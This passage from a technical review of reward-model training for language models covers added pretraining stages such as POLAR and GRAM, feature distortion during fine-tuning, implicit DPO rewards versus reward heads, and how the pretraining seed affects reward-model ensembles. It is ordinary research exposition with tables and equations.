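The stage helped in every case, and most when labels were scarce. For the larger model, the gain fell from 3.3 points with 7,000 pairs to 0.3 with 800,000. For the smaller one, it fell from 2.6 to a little over 1 and then levelled off. The 7-billion-parameter model did as well with the stage on 7,000 pairs as it did without the stage on 800,000. This suggests that the stage had about the same effect as a hundred times as many labels, a comparison similar to the "effective data transferred" that Hernandez and colleagues measured for code. The figure is only a rough guide, because the datasets also differ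 in quality and content.

The gains were uneven. With 7,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model rose from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent on one set of programming comparisons, from 69.9 to 77.2 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, and from 64.8 to 66.7 per cent on the choices of chatbot users. StackExchange has many questions about programming and mathematics, so part of the improvement may come from training on the subjects tested.

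It is also unclear what this experiment varies. Upvotes are human preferences, even if nobody collected them to train reward models, so the stage amounts to adding 15 million cheaper preference labels. Mixing the votes with the final preference data in one training run would show whether the votes need a separate stage.

### Learning to tell language models apart

An added stage can also work without human judgements. Sellam, Das and Parikh built an early example, *BLEURT* (2020), a learned metric that scores a piece of text by comparing it with a human-written reference. They started from BERT and made millions of altered Wikipedia sentences by replacing or deleting words, or by translating sentences into another language and back. They trained BERT to predict, among other things, how existing automatic metrics would score each altered sentence against the original, and then trained it on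 human ratings of translations. When the test translations were much better than the training ones, the version with the added stage lost far less accuracy than the version without it.

Dou and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to reward models on a much larger scale. Their method, POLAR, also judges a response against a reference. Training starts by teaching the reward model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model.

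To make an example, they take the opening of a document and have two language models continue it, drawn at random from a pool of 184 models and intermediate checkpoints. One of them writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the other writes one, B₁. The reward model reads the opening p together with two continuations and returns a score, and the loss is

L = −log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but "preferred" now means "by the same author as A₁". The author of each text is already recorded, so no one has to label the data by hand. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of such text, and the 1.8-billion-parameter version on 0.94 trillion.

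Human judgements come in afterwards. For 150,000 prompts, people ranked three responses from best (A) to worst (C), and the model trained on

L = −log σ(r(p, A, B) − r(p, A, C))

so that the second-best response counts as closer to the best one than the worst does. In reinforcement learning, a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 supplies a reference answer to each prompt, and the policy earns reward for responses that score as close to it.

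The motivation comes from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy π* satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Every reward function of this kind is therefore a comparison between two policies, and Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model should learn to tell policies apart. The equation does not fully support this conclusion. It describes the reward for reaching one particular target policy, whereas the training teaches the model to detect anything that identifies which policy wrote a response, including habits unrelated to quality.

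One of their examples shows both the strength and the weakness. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer giving the correct number, three. The 7-billion-parameter model gave an identical response a score of 0.69 and a reworded one −1.34. A response with the reference's wording but a wrong number got −9.52, so the model wasn't just matching words. But a correct answer that first spelled out the letters got −6.48, even though someone who asked for an explanation might well have preferred it.

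The method saves labels but not computing time. Pretraining the larger version took 912 graphics processors 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours, while fine-tuning on human rankings took about 8 processor-hours. The claim that the method needs far fewer labels than other reward models is true of *WorldPM*, which used 15 million votes, but one of the Skywork reward models in the comparison trained on 80,000 pairs, fewer than POLAR's 150,000 ranked examples.

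### What the added stage contributes to POLAR

POLAR differs from an ordinary reward model in its second pretraining stage and its use of reference answers, so comparing it with other reward models can't show which one matters. Dou and colleagues therefore removed each in turn. According to their appendix, the versions without the second stage, like POLAR, start from pretrained InternLM2.5 language models and train on the same human rankings.

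The table gives the accuracy of each version of the reward model on preference pairs. Under "Policy", it gives the average score on 20 benchmarks of an 8-billion-parameter language model after PPO with that reward model. The language model's average before PPO was 56.49.

| Version | Policy, 1.8B reward model | Policy, 7B reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
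| Without the added stage | 59.45 | 60.76 | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| Without the stage or references | 57.60 | 59.73 | 63.3 | 70.8 |

The second pretraining stage raised the policy's score by 3.2 points with the smaller reward model, about half of POLAR's total improvement over the untrained policy, and by 2.4 points with the larger, a little over a third of the total. Accuracy on preference pairs changed little, rising by 1.4 points for the smaller model and falling by 0.2 for the larger, so measuring only accuracy would have made the stage look nearly worthless. Perhaps a reward model trained on text from 184 sources handles the unfamiliar responses that a policy writes during reinforcement learning better.

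The second pretraining stage contributed little to the paper's most striking accuracy figures. POLAR's 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.0 per cent on science and technology questions, where the best competing reward model scored 54.8, and 85.5 per cent on creative writing, against 57.9. Without the stage, the same model scored 77.4 and 86.8. Without the stage or the references, it scored 54.8 and 65.8. The references, and training in how to use them, explain nearly all of the lead. In this test, the reference is the top-ranked response to each prompt, and the reward model has to pick which of two other responses ranked second, so resemblance to the reference is a strong clue.

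The clue is useful even without human rankings. After the added stage alone, the smaller model was right on 66.3 per cent of pairs. Dou and colleagues regard this as a failure, and it is well below the 74.0 per cent reached after fine-tuning, but it is clearly better than guessing. It is also about level with the 65.5 per cent they got by measuring similarity between OpenAI text embeddings of the response and the reference, so knowing who wrote a text seems to be about as informative about its quality as knowing roughly what it is about.

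The policy gains also came mostly from seven of the 20 benchmarks, which test open-ended requests and instruction following. These seven account for roughly 70 per cent of the stage's benefit with the smaller reward model and 85 per cent with the larger. The stage added only 1.0 and 1.4 points on mathematics. A reward model trained to recognise authors may be good at moving a policy towards the style of the strong models that wrote the references, and automatic judges of open-ended answers may like that style. But the policy did not improve just by copying the references, since ordinary supervised training on them left its average at 56.44, almost exactly where it started.

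These results make it difficult to compare POLAR's stage with training on forum votes. A 72-billion-parameter *WorldPM* model, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, brought the same policy to 60.49. POLAR's 7-billion-parameter version brought it to 63.18 with the added stage and 60.76 without it, so references alone were enough to match a model ten times its size. A fair test would use the same starting model, preference data and access to references for both stages.

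### Writing responses before judging them

A much smaller stage can help too. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, work with generative reward models, which read a prompt and two responses and output "A" or "B" for the better one. They started from instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Before showing them any preferences, they trained them to write both responses to a prompt x, one after the other:

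L = −log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

Here y_a and y_b are the two responses and π is the probability the model assigns to them. The second term makes the model predict one response given the other, which the researchers expect to teach it how responses to the same prompt differ. They used 400,000 pairs from a public preference collection with the labels hidden, then fine-tuned the model on the same collection with its labels.

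The 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.1 per cent on RewardBench, 11 points above a reward model with a head trained on the same preferences. The added stage accounts for only part of this gain. A plain generative reward model scored 80.0, so the change of format accounts for about 6 points. The other 5 reflect both the added stage and label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of each label. Removing only the added stage lowered the score by 3.9 points, and removing only the second term of its loss lowered it by 1.9.

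This seems to contradict Askell and colleagues, who found no benefit from a stage of pure language modelling. The choice of training text may explain the difference. Askell and colleagues trained their models on forum posts and then had them judge other kinds of writing, while Wang, Gan and colleagues used paired responses from the same collection as the later preferences. The generative format may also matter, since a model that answers in words needs no new reward head and can more directly use what it learned from writing responses.

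One experiment adapted models to summaries to test how much it matters that the unlabelled training text matches the labelled text. Each model trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, and all but one first trained on 100,000 unlabelled response pairs.

| Unlabelled pairs in the added stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries filtered out | 67.4 |
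| General, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Material close to the final task helped most, but well over half of the gain remained when the stage contained no summaries. The baseline's accuracy of 56.5 per cent is little better than guessing, which looks surprisingly weak for an instruction-tuned model with 5,000 labels, and a better-tuned baseline might shrink all three gains. In a related test, a model given GRAM's full training needed only 3,000 summary comparisons to reach 75.6 per cent, while one trained on 92,000 comparisons reached 77.8. The full training includes general preference labels, so this saving in labels does not come from the unlabelled stage alone.

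Unlike POLAR, GRAM did nearly as well with no preference training, probably because an instruction-tuned Llama can already judge responses when asked to. Its earlier training included human preferences, so some of what looks like learning from unlabelled text may be knowledge the model had from the start.

The added stage also helped when the reward model was used to select responses and train a policy. In best-of-n sampling with up to 244 responses, the baselines' picks scored worse on a separate reward model once n became large, whereas GRAM's did not. After PPO, a policy trained with GRAM won 12.6 per cent of comparisons against a fixed reference system, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 8.8 per cent for a policy trained with a generative reward model that had label smoothing but no added stage, and 4.6 per cent for the policy before PPO.

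## How fine-tuning keeps or damages what was inherited

A good starting checkpoint helps only if its useful features survive reward-model training. That training usually changes every layer to fit one set of preference pairs, which can make the network worse at judging other kinds of text. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training the network to keep predicting text while it learns preferences. They have also compared ways of getting a score from the same checkpoint. All these experiments start from pretrained weights.

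### How a new head disturbs the layers below it

A new reward head is a random vector u, so its first scores are meaningless. Gradient descent reduces the loss by simultaneously changing u and the hidden representations used to compute the scores. For each pair, it pushes the representation of the preferred response in the direction of u and that of the rejected response in the opposite direction. Because u initially points in an arbitrary direction, the pretrained layers begin to change in ways unrelated to quality.

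*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically how fine-tuning can harm performance on unfamiliar inputs even when the pretrained features are excellent. It analyses a very simple network, f(x) = v · Bx, in which the matrix B turns the input x into features and the head v turns the features into an answer. Training with squared error changes B only in directions that occur in the training inputs. An input at right angles to all of them keeps its original features, but the head has adapted to the changed features.

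Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, the pretrained feature is their sum, and the right answer is twice that sum. In every training example x₂ is zero. If only the head trains, it learns to multiply the feature by 2, and the network is right for all inputs. If the head starts at zero and both layers train together in very small steps, the feature becomes about 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the head multiplies it by about 1.25. The network still fits the training examples perfectly, but its weight on x₂ is about 1.25 instead of 2.

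The main theorem sets a minimum for the out-of-distribution error L:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ² / ‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w contains the weights of the true function, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. σ measures how much the unfamiliar inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The right-hand side depends on the initial head v₀ through φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|, which is large when v₀ is far from the ideal head v*. If the features are nearly perfect and v₀ is far from v*, the right-hand side is positive, so some error is unavoidable.

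The bound holds at every step of training, so stopping early does not help. It also covers a head that starts at zero, so the damage doesn't depend on large random weights. But when the pretrained features are poor, the right-hand side can be negative, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

The remedy is to train the head alone first and then the whole network. In the example above, a head that has already learned to multiply by 2 leaves no error to correct, so the feature stays intact. Kumar and colleagues proved that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, though training only the head would then be enough. For imperfect features, they relied on experiments with image classifiers. For example, they trained one classifier on sketches and tested it on paintings, and trained another on satellite pictures of North America and tested it on satellite pictures of Africa.

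| Training method | Held-out accuracy, six datasets | Out-of-distribution accuracy, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On eight of the ten out-of-distribution test sets, training the whole network did worse than training only the head. The two exceptions were sets designed to resemble the training data closely. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, training the whole network reached only 61.3 per cent accuracy, against 67.1 per cent for training the head alone.

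The evidence for training the head first is stronger than the evidence for the exact mechanism. On a set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The familiar features moved more, as predicted, but in the simple network the unfamiliar ones would not have moved at all. A deep network applies the same weights to every input, so training on one kind of image also changes the features of others. Training the head first reduced both movements to about an eighteenth of their size.

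### Keeping the language head during training

Reward models show the same damage, at least when labels are scarce. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* compares fine-tuning the backbone with keeping it frozen. With 8,000 training pairs, the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the frozen one on one of two out-of-distribution sets, but with 40,000 or 400,000 pairs it was more accurate on both. Fine-tuning can therefore do some damage and still be worthwhile. The paper's method, GRM ("generalizable reward model"), is meant to give the benefit without the damage.

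GRM adds a reward head but keeps the original language head, so that both read the same hidden representation. The reward head learns from preferences while the language head learns to predict the preferred response. The combined loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_text = −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x))

where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, σ is the logistic function, and π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the language head gives to the preferred response. The default settings are α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The text loss matters more than such a small α suggests, because it adds up over all the tokens in the response. If a response has 300 tokens and the average log probability per token is −1, L_text is about 30 and adds 0.3 to the total, compared with 0.69 from an untrained reward head.

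For a response of that length, L_text is almost exactly β times the ordinary language-modelling loss. In the paper's tests, the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.001 (α times β) did about as well, so the unusual formula is probably not important.

The researchers derived the text loss by imagining a reward model trained against an adversary, a policy that seeks high scores without moving far from a reference model. A known formula gives the best such policy for any reward. Substituting it into the training objective adds two terms, one identical to the DPO loss and one that raises the probability of preferred responses. GRM replaces this ideal policy with a separate language head, so the derivation no longer applies exactly. It is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

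The main experiments started from an instruction-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The out-of-distribution tests used both human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions and the HHH-Alignment benchmark, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Held-out, 40,000 pairs | HHH, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | Held-out, 400,000 pairs | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
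|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Average of three fine-tuned models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM improved accuracy more on the out-of-distribution sets than on held-out pairs, and more with 40,000 training pairs than with 400,000. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat ordinary fine-tuning with 400,000 on both out-of-distribution sets and was only slightly behind it on held-out pairs. We would expect this if ordinary training damages general features and a larger dataset makes up for part of the loss.

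But the text loss also gives the network more to learn from, since it trains on every token of the preferred response. To test whether this explains the gains, the researchers replaced the preferred responses in the text loss with an equal number of samples from an ordinary pretraining corpus. With 400,000 pairs, the results were about the same (79.2 on HHH and 74.3 on MT-Bench). With 40,000, this version kept half of the HHH gain and nearly all of the MT-Bench gain. Text unrelated to the preferences therefore provided much of the benefit, which is the paper's best evidence that GRM works by preserving what the network already had.

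The result of replacing the text loss with a DPO loss supports the same conclusion. With 40,000 preference pairs, the DPO loss raised the HHH score only from 70.3 to 71.6, even though it also trained the language head on the preference data. A DPO loss mainly trains the language head to separate preferred from rejected responses, so it does less to keep the network good at predicting text.

GRM's default reward head has a hidden layer, whereas the ordinary model's head is linear, so the table compares two different heads. A version of GRM with a linear head also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on RewardBench. With the 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 64.5 to 69.5 with 40,000 pairs and from 68.2 to 71.5 with 400,000. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised the average from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000.

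About 60 per cent of Mistral's ten-point gain came from the Reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing, which does nothing to preserve text prediction, raised the same score to 79.7. Reasoning scores evidently vary a lot with small changes in training, so a large gain there is weak evidence about whether features were distorted.

GRM was also more robust to optimisation. The researchers trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model, then used the trained models to choose among up to 405 responses. With Mistral, the gold score of the chosen responses rose by about 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. In PPO without a penalty for leaving the initial policy, the gold score soon fell with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. When the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of the labels,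 the gold score with GRM still reached more than 1.0 without a marked decline.

The main experiments may understate the problem, because LoRA restricts how far the network can move from its starting weights. In one test without LoRA, which trained every weight of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, GRM scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same starting checkpoint and training data. The paper did not test the simpler remedy of training the head first, so it is unclear whether these gains require the text loss. Preserving the inherited features can also preserve unwanted ones, and differences in values between starting checkpoints persist in GRM models.

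### Earlier uses of a joint loss

Before GRM, Askell and colleagues had already trained a model to predict text while it learned to score it. They included a language-modelling loss on the better text in their added pretraining stage and found that it helped. That stage prepared the model for later fine-tuning, whereas GRM uses the text loss during the final training on preferences.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a joint loss to train a verifier, which is closely related to a reward model. A verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and its labels come from checking the final answer instead of from human preferences. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 school mathematics problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and trained a second GPT-3 model as the verifier to identify the correct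 ones. The verifier also continued training on writing the original human solutions. The two kinds of data were used in equal amounts, so each human solution appeared 100 times.

The verifier did better with the joint loss than with the verification loss alone. Cobbe and colleagues' explanation is that understanding the language of solutions should help in judging them. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the result does not show better generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of problem. Repeated training on the human solutions may also have taught the verifier more mathematics, in which case the benefit would come from new knowledge as well as preserved features.

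Cobbe and colleagues also largely avoided a random head. They took the score from the language head's output for one reserved vocabulary token, adjusted by two new parameters, instead of adding a vector with thousands of random weights. The verifier did slightly better when it started from the model fine-tuned to write solutions than from the plain pretrained model.

### Scores from token probabilities

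A language model can also score a response without a new head, by the probability it assigns to the text. Askell and colleagues tried this with models trained only to imitate the better response in each pair. On summaries and common-sense completions, where one answer is better but neither is strictly right, reward models with a head did far better than the imitation models. On tasks with right and wrong answers, such as telling working programs from broken ones, the two methods did about equally well. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the imitation models were not trained on the worse responses and so had less to learn from.

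DPO removes that difference, because it trains the language model on both responses. The implicit reward it produces is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the trained language model and π₀ is the model it started from. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared this reward with an ordinary reward head, using the same starting checkpoints and preference data for both. They used three instruction-tuned models with two to seven billion parameters, trained each on one of three preference datasets, and tested it on held-out pairs and on five other datasets.

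Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the reward head and the implicit reward were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy on held-out pairs. On the other datasets, the reward head was 2.8 points more accurate on average and won over 90 per cent of the comparisons. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar data was clearest for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. There, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate on held-out pairs but 2.0 points less accurate on the other datasets, so a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have picked the reward model that generalised worse.

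Lin and colleagues then tested the effect of new prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. In a separate experiment, they kept the same prompts but used responses from a different language model. The implicit reward did worse than the reward head in both. After two more rounds of DPO, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent when the reward head ranked the training responses, but only to 11.1 per cent when the implicit reward ranked them.

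In one exception, Lin and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on votes from a public chatbot site, and the implicit reward scored 60.1 on RewardBench, compared with 56.3 for the reward head. Most of the difference came from Reasoning, where the implicit reward led by more than 11 points.

### Why a reward head copes better with new wording

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by asking how one step of training on a preference pair changes the score of some other response. If the hidden representations stay fixed and only the head trains, the score of a new prompt x′ and response y′ changes by

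Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses. The words of the new response matter only through its hidden representation. If pretraining has given "Yes, I agree" and "That's right" similar representations, then raising the score of one raises the score of the other.

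The implicit reward also depends on the particular tokens in a response. Probabilities must add up to one, so making one wording more likely takes probability away from alternatives at the same position. Training can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the implicit reward is exactly 50 per cent accurate on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, however good the representations are. The theorem assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, that every training response is a single token, that both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The result holds because the language head has a separate row of weights for each token, and training on a pair of tokens changes only those two tokens' rows. Two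 unseen tokens keep the same relative probability as before, so their implicit rewards remain tied.

A reward head uses one vector for all responses, so it has no such limit. After enough training, the head correctly ranks every new pair that u* ranks correctly, where u* is the direction that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. How well u* ranks new pairs depends entirely on the hidden representations. The theorem shows how a reward head could use what pretraining taught, but it doesn't establish that pretrained representations are good enough for u* to rank new pairs well.

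In a small experiment on an easy task, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement, and tested them on reworded responses. Reward heads ranked every pair correctly. Implicit rewards were right on all the original responses but on only about 2 per cent of the reworded ones, so training had lowered the rewards of the agreeing paraphrases relative to the disagreeing ones. For the reward heads, the widest-margin direction ranked all the reworded pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97 per cent in the models that had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning was hardly necessary for this result.

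The larger experiments used full preference datasets and trained all the weights, so the theorem's assumptions no longer held. The table shows average accuracies for six instruction-tuned starting models.

| Training data | Test pairs | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general) | Held-out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (general) | Reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
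| UltraFeedback (general) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | General requests and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The results for reworded text and a different set of mathematics problems fit the explanation, although even the reward head lost almost nine points when the wording or language changed. The explanation does not account for the implicit reward's ten-point lead on mathematics and code after general training. Lin and colleagues found the opposite for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback. The reward head scored 83.0 on RewardBench's Reasoning category, and the implicit reward scored 71.7. The reward head's advantage is well supported for new wording and other collections of chat responses, but not for new subjects.

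The last row shows that after training on mathematics alone, neither method did noticeably better than guessing on general requests and code, even though all six models had been through both pretraining and instruction tuning. Whatever the models had already learned about good answers, training on mathematics preferences did not make their scores reflect it on other subjects.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model does worse because it has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward was right on 99.3 per cent of test pairs and the reward head on 98.0 per cent. The language model behind the implicit reward did not produce a single correct route, so it had learned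 to recognise correct routes without learning to write them.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language head and gives its judgement in words. In the simplest version, the prompt asks whether a response is good, and the probability of the answer "Yes" is the score. Comparing "Yes" with "No" makes the relation to a reward head clear:

log(P(Yes) / P(No)) = ⟨U_Yes − U_No, h⟩

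U_Yes and U_No are the language head's weights for the two words, and h is the hidden representation just before the answer. The formula is the same as for a reward head, except that the weight vector comes from pretraining instead of random initialisation. If Kumar and colleagues are right that a badly initialised head causes fine-tuning to distort features, fine-tuning should distort this model's features less, though their experiments did not cover this design.

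Razin and colleagues' 2025 study also covered generative reward models and found that its main conclusions about reward heads hold for them too. Scoring from the language head is therefore not a weakness in itself. A generative reward depends on a separate answer about the whole response, rather than on the probabilities of the response's own words, as an implicit reward does.

Other generative models write out an explanation before their verdict, so they can use inherited abilities, such as working through a calculation, that producing a single score doesn't directly use. Results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. Generative models did better than reward heads on non-English inputs in *M-RewardBench* and on RewardBench in the 2025 GRAM experiments, but the best generative judge in Zhou and Li's 2026 benchmark was less consistent when prompts were reworded. That judge was a general-purpose model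 ranking four responses at once, so its size, training and task may all have contributed. Fine-tuning one checkpoint on the same pairs in both formats, then testing both versions on new wording, languages and subjects, would show more clearly which format makes better use of pretraining.

### Preserved features and random weights

These experiments support the idea that reward models generalise partly through features they inherit. GRM's gains with unrelated text are the most direct evidence for reward models, because that text contained no information about the preferences. Razin and colleagues add a plausible account of how a reward head uses the features. But protecting pretrained features can only show what is lost when training damages them. A badly distorted pretrained network may still be far better than one trained from scratch. In image experiments, Kumar and colleagues report that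 head-only training and whole-network fine-tuning both beat training from scratch, even though whole-network fine-tuning distorts the features.

Training a network with random weights on GRM's combined loss would test the explanation further. That network has no useful features to preserve, so if preservation is the main benefit, a text loss on the same small amount of data should help much less. If it helped just as much, the gains would have to come from something else, such as less overfitting or the additional training signal. Training the same random network with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would also provide the missing baseline of a reward model trained from scratch.

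## Errors and values inherited from pretraining

When preference data don't determine a reward model's score for a text, the score depends partly on the pretrained model it started from. The pretrained features that help a reward model judge unfamiliar text may also introduce mistakes and biases that nobody chose. Researchers have looked for these by starting from different pretrained models, training each on the same preference data, and checking where the resulting reward models' scores differ. None of these comparisons included a reward model trained from scratch.

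### Pretraining runs that differ only in the random seed

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes. T5 is a language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. The five runs at each size used the same architecture, objective and corpus, and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which part of the corpus the model read.

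They then fine-tuned each of the 15 pretrained models five times per task, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. In the third, models were trained on labels for single examples to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source.

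The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another on accuracy. The largest averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries and 69.2 per cent on assistant replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

However, the reward models often disagreed about which response was best. The table shows the percentage of the time that two reward models picked the same response out of 16. If they picked at random, they would agree about 6 per cent of the time.

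| Size of reward model | Summaries, different pretraining runs | Summaries, same run | Assistant replies, different pretraining runs | Assistant replies, same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 44.7 | 69.5 | 40.6 | 62.0 |
| 770 million | 39.4 | 65.1 | 41.3 | 57.9 |
| 3 billion | 40.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 54.7 |

When choosing from 16 responses, reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time at every model size. Models from the same run agreed more often, so the pretraining seed affected choices that the preference data did not determine. The pretraining seed had less effect in larger models, mainly because fine-tuning seeds mattered more there. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since two responses can be equally good.

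In a test with 3-billion-parameter reward models, one model was used to choose the best of 64 candidate summaries. By that model's scores, the chosen summary was 2.21 points better than an average one. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. This suggests that reward models with the same pretraining shared some of the choosing model's overestimate.

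Errors inherited from pretraining matter when one reward model is used to check another. Eisenstein and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, optimised a policy against one and measured the results with the other. Both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the second may have missed some of the errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

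Changing the seed is about the smallest change possible in pretraining. Llama and Gemma also differ in corpus, architecture and later training, so reward models built on them could differ considerably more than these T5 models did.

### Ensembles with a shared start

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them into an ensemble should give a more reliable score. Disagreement among the models can also signal that the score is uncertain, which could help researchers choose which pairs to send to human labellers.

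*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ensembles of reward models that all started from the same pretrained language model. Each member had its own randomly initialised reward head and a different random selection of the training pairs, and training updated every layer. The ensemble chose 4,096 comparisons of summaries to learn from, out of a pool of about 93,000. It was no more accurate than an ensemble trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

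To find out why, they used a reward model trained on all the human data as an artificial labeller, so that they knew the true probability of each choice. They then measured whether the members disagreed most on the pairs where the ensemble was most wrong. The members were often wrong together, so the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

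Gleave and Irving suspect that this happened because the members all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained weights, but this also makes the members alike. Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that summarisation is a narrow task on which random selection may be hard to beat. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one.

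Eisenstein and colleagues tested much the same idea with ensembles of five reward models. The members of one kind of ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while those of the other shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt, they added a small penalty on (r(A) + r(B))², which keeps the members' scores on a comparable scale.

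The table shows how often the response chosen by 3-billion-parameter reward models beat an ordinary response from the same policy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles used the average of their members' scores.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0 | 81.6 |

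The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data and could share some of the errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as a judge. On summaries, PaLM 2's judgments also showed an advantage for varied pretraining. On assistant replies, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat a single reward model.

Varied pretraining helped most when the reward models were small and optimisation against them was strong. In reinforcement learning on assistant replies with 220-million-parameter reward models, the researchers halved the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger reward model's score for the resulting replies fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the ensemble from one pretraining run, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 with the ensemble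 from five pretraining runs. The difference between the two kinds of ensemble was much smaller with 3-billion-parameter reward models. On summaries at the weakest penalty, the ensembles scored 2.37 and 2.36, and a single reward model scored 1.73.

These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion, although Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure how well disagreement predicted error. Current methods still often build the whole ensemble from one pretrained model because this takes less compute. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) puts an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model and treats the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. If the frozen model represents a good and a bad answer in nearly the same way, all the small networks receive nearly the same input for both, so their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

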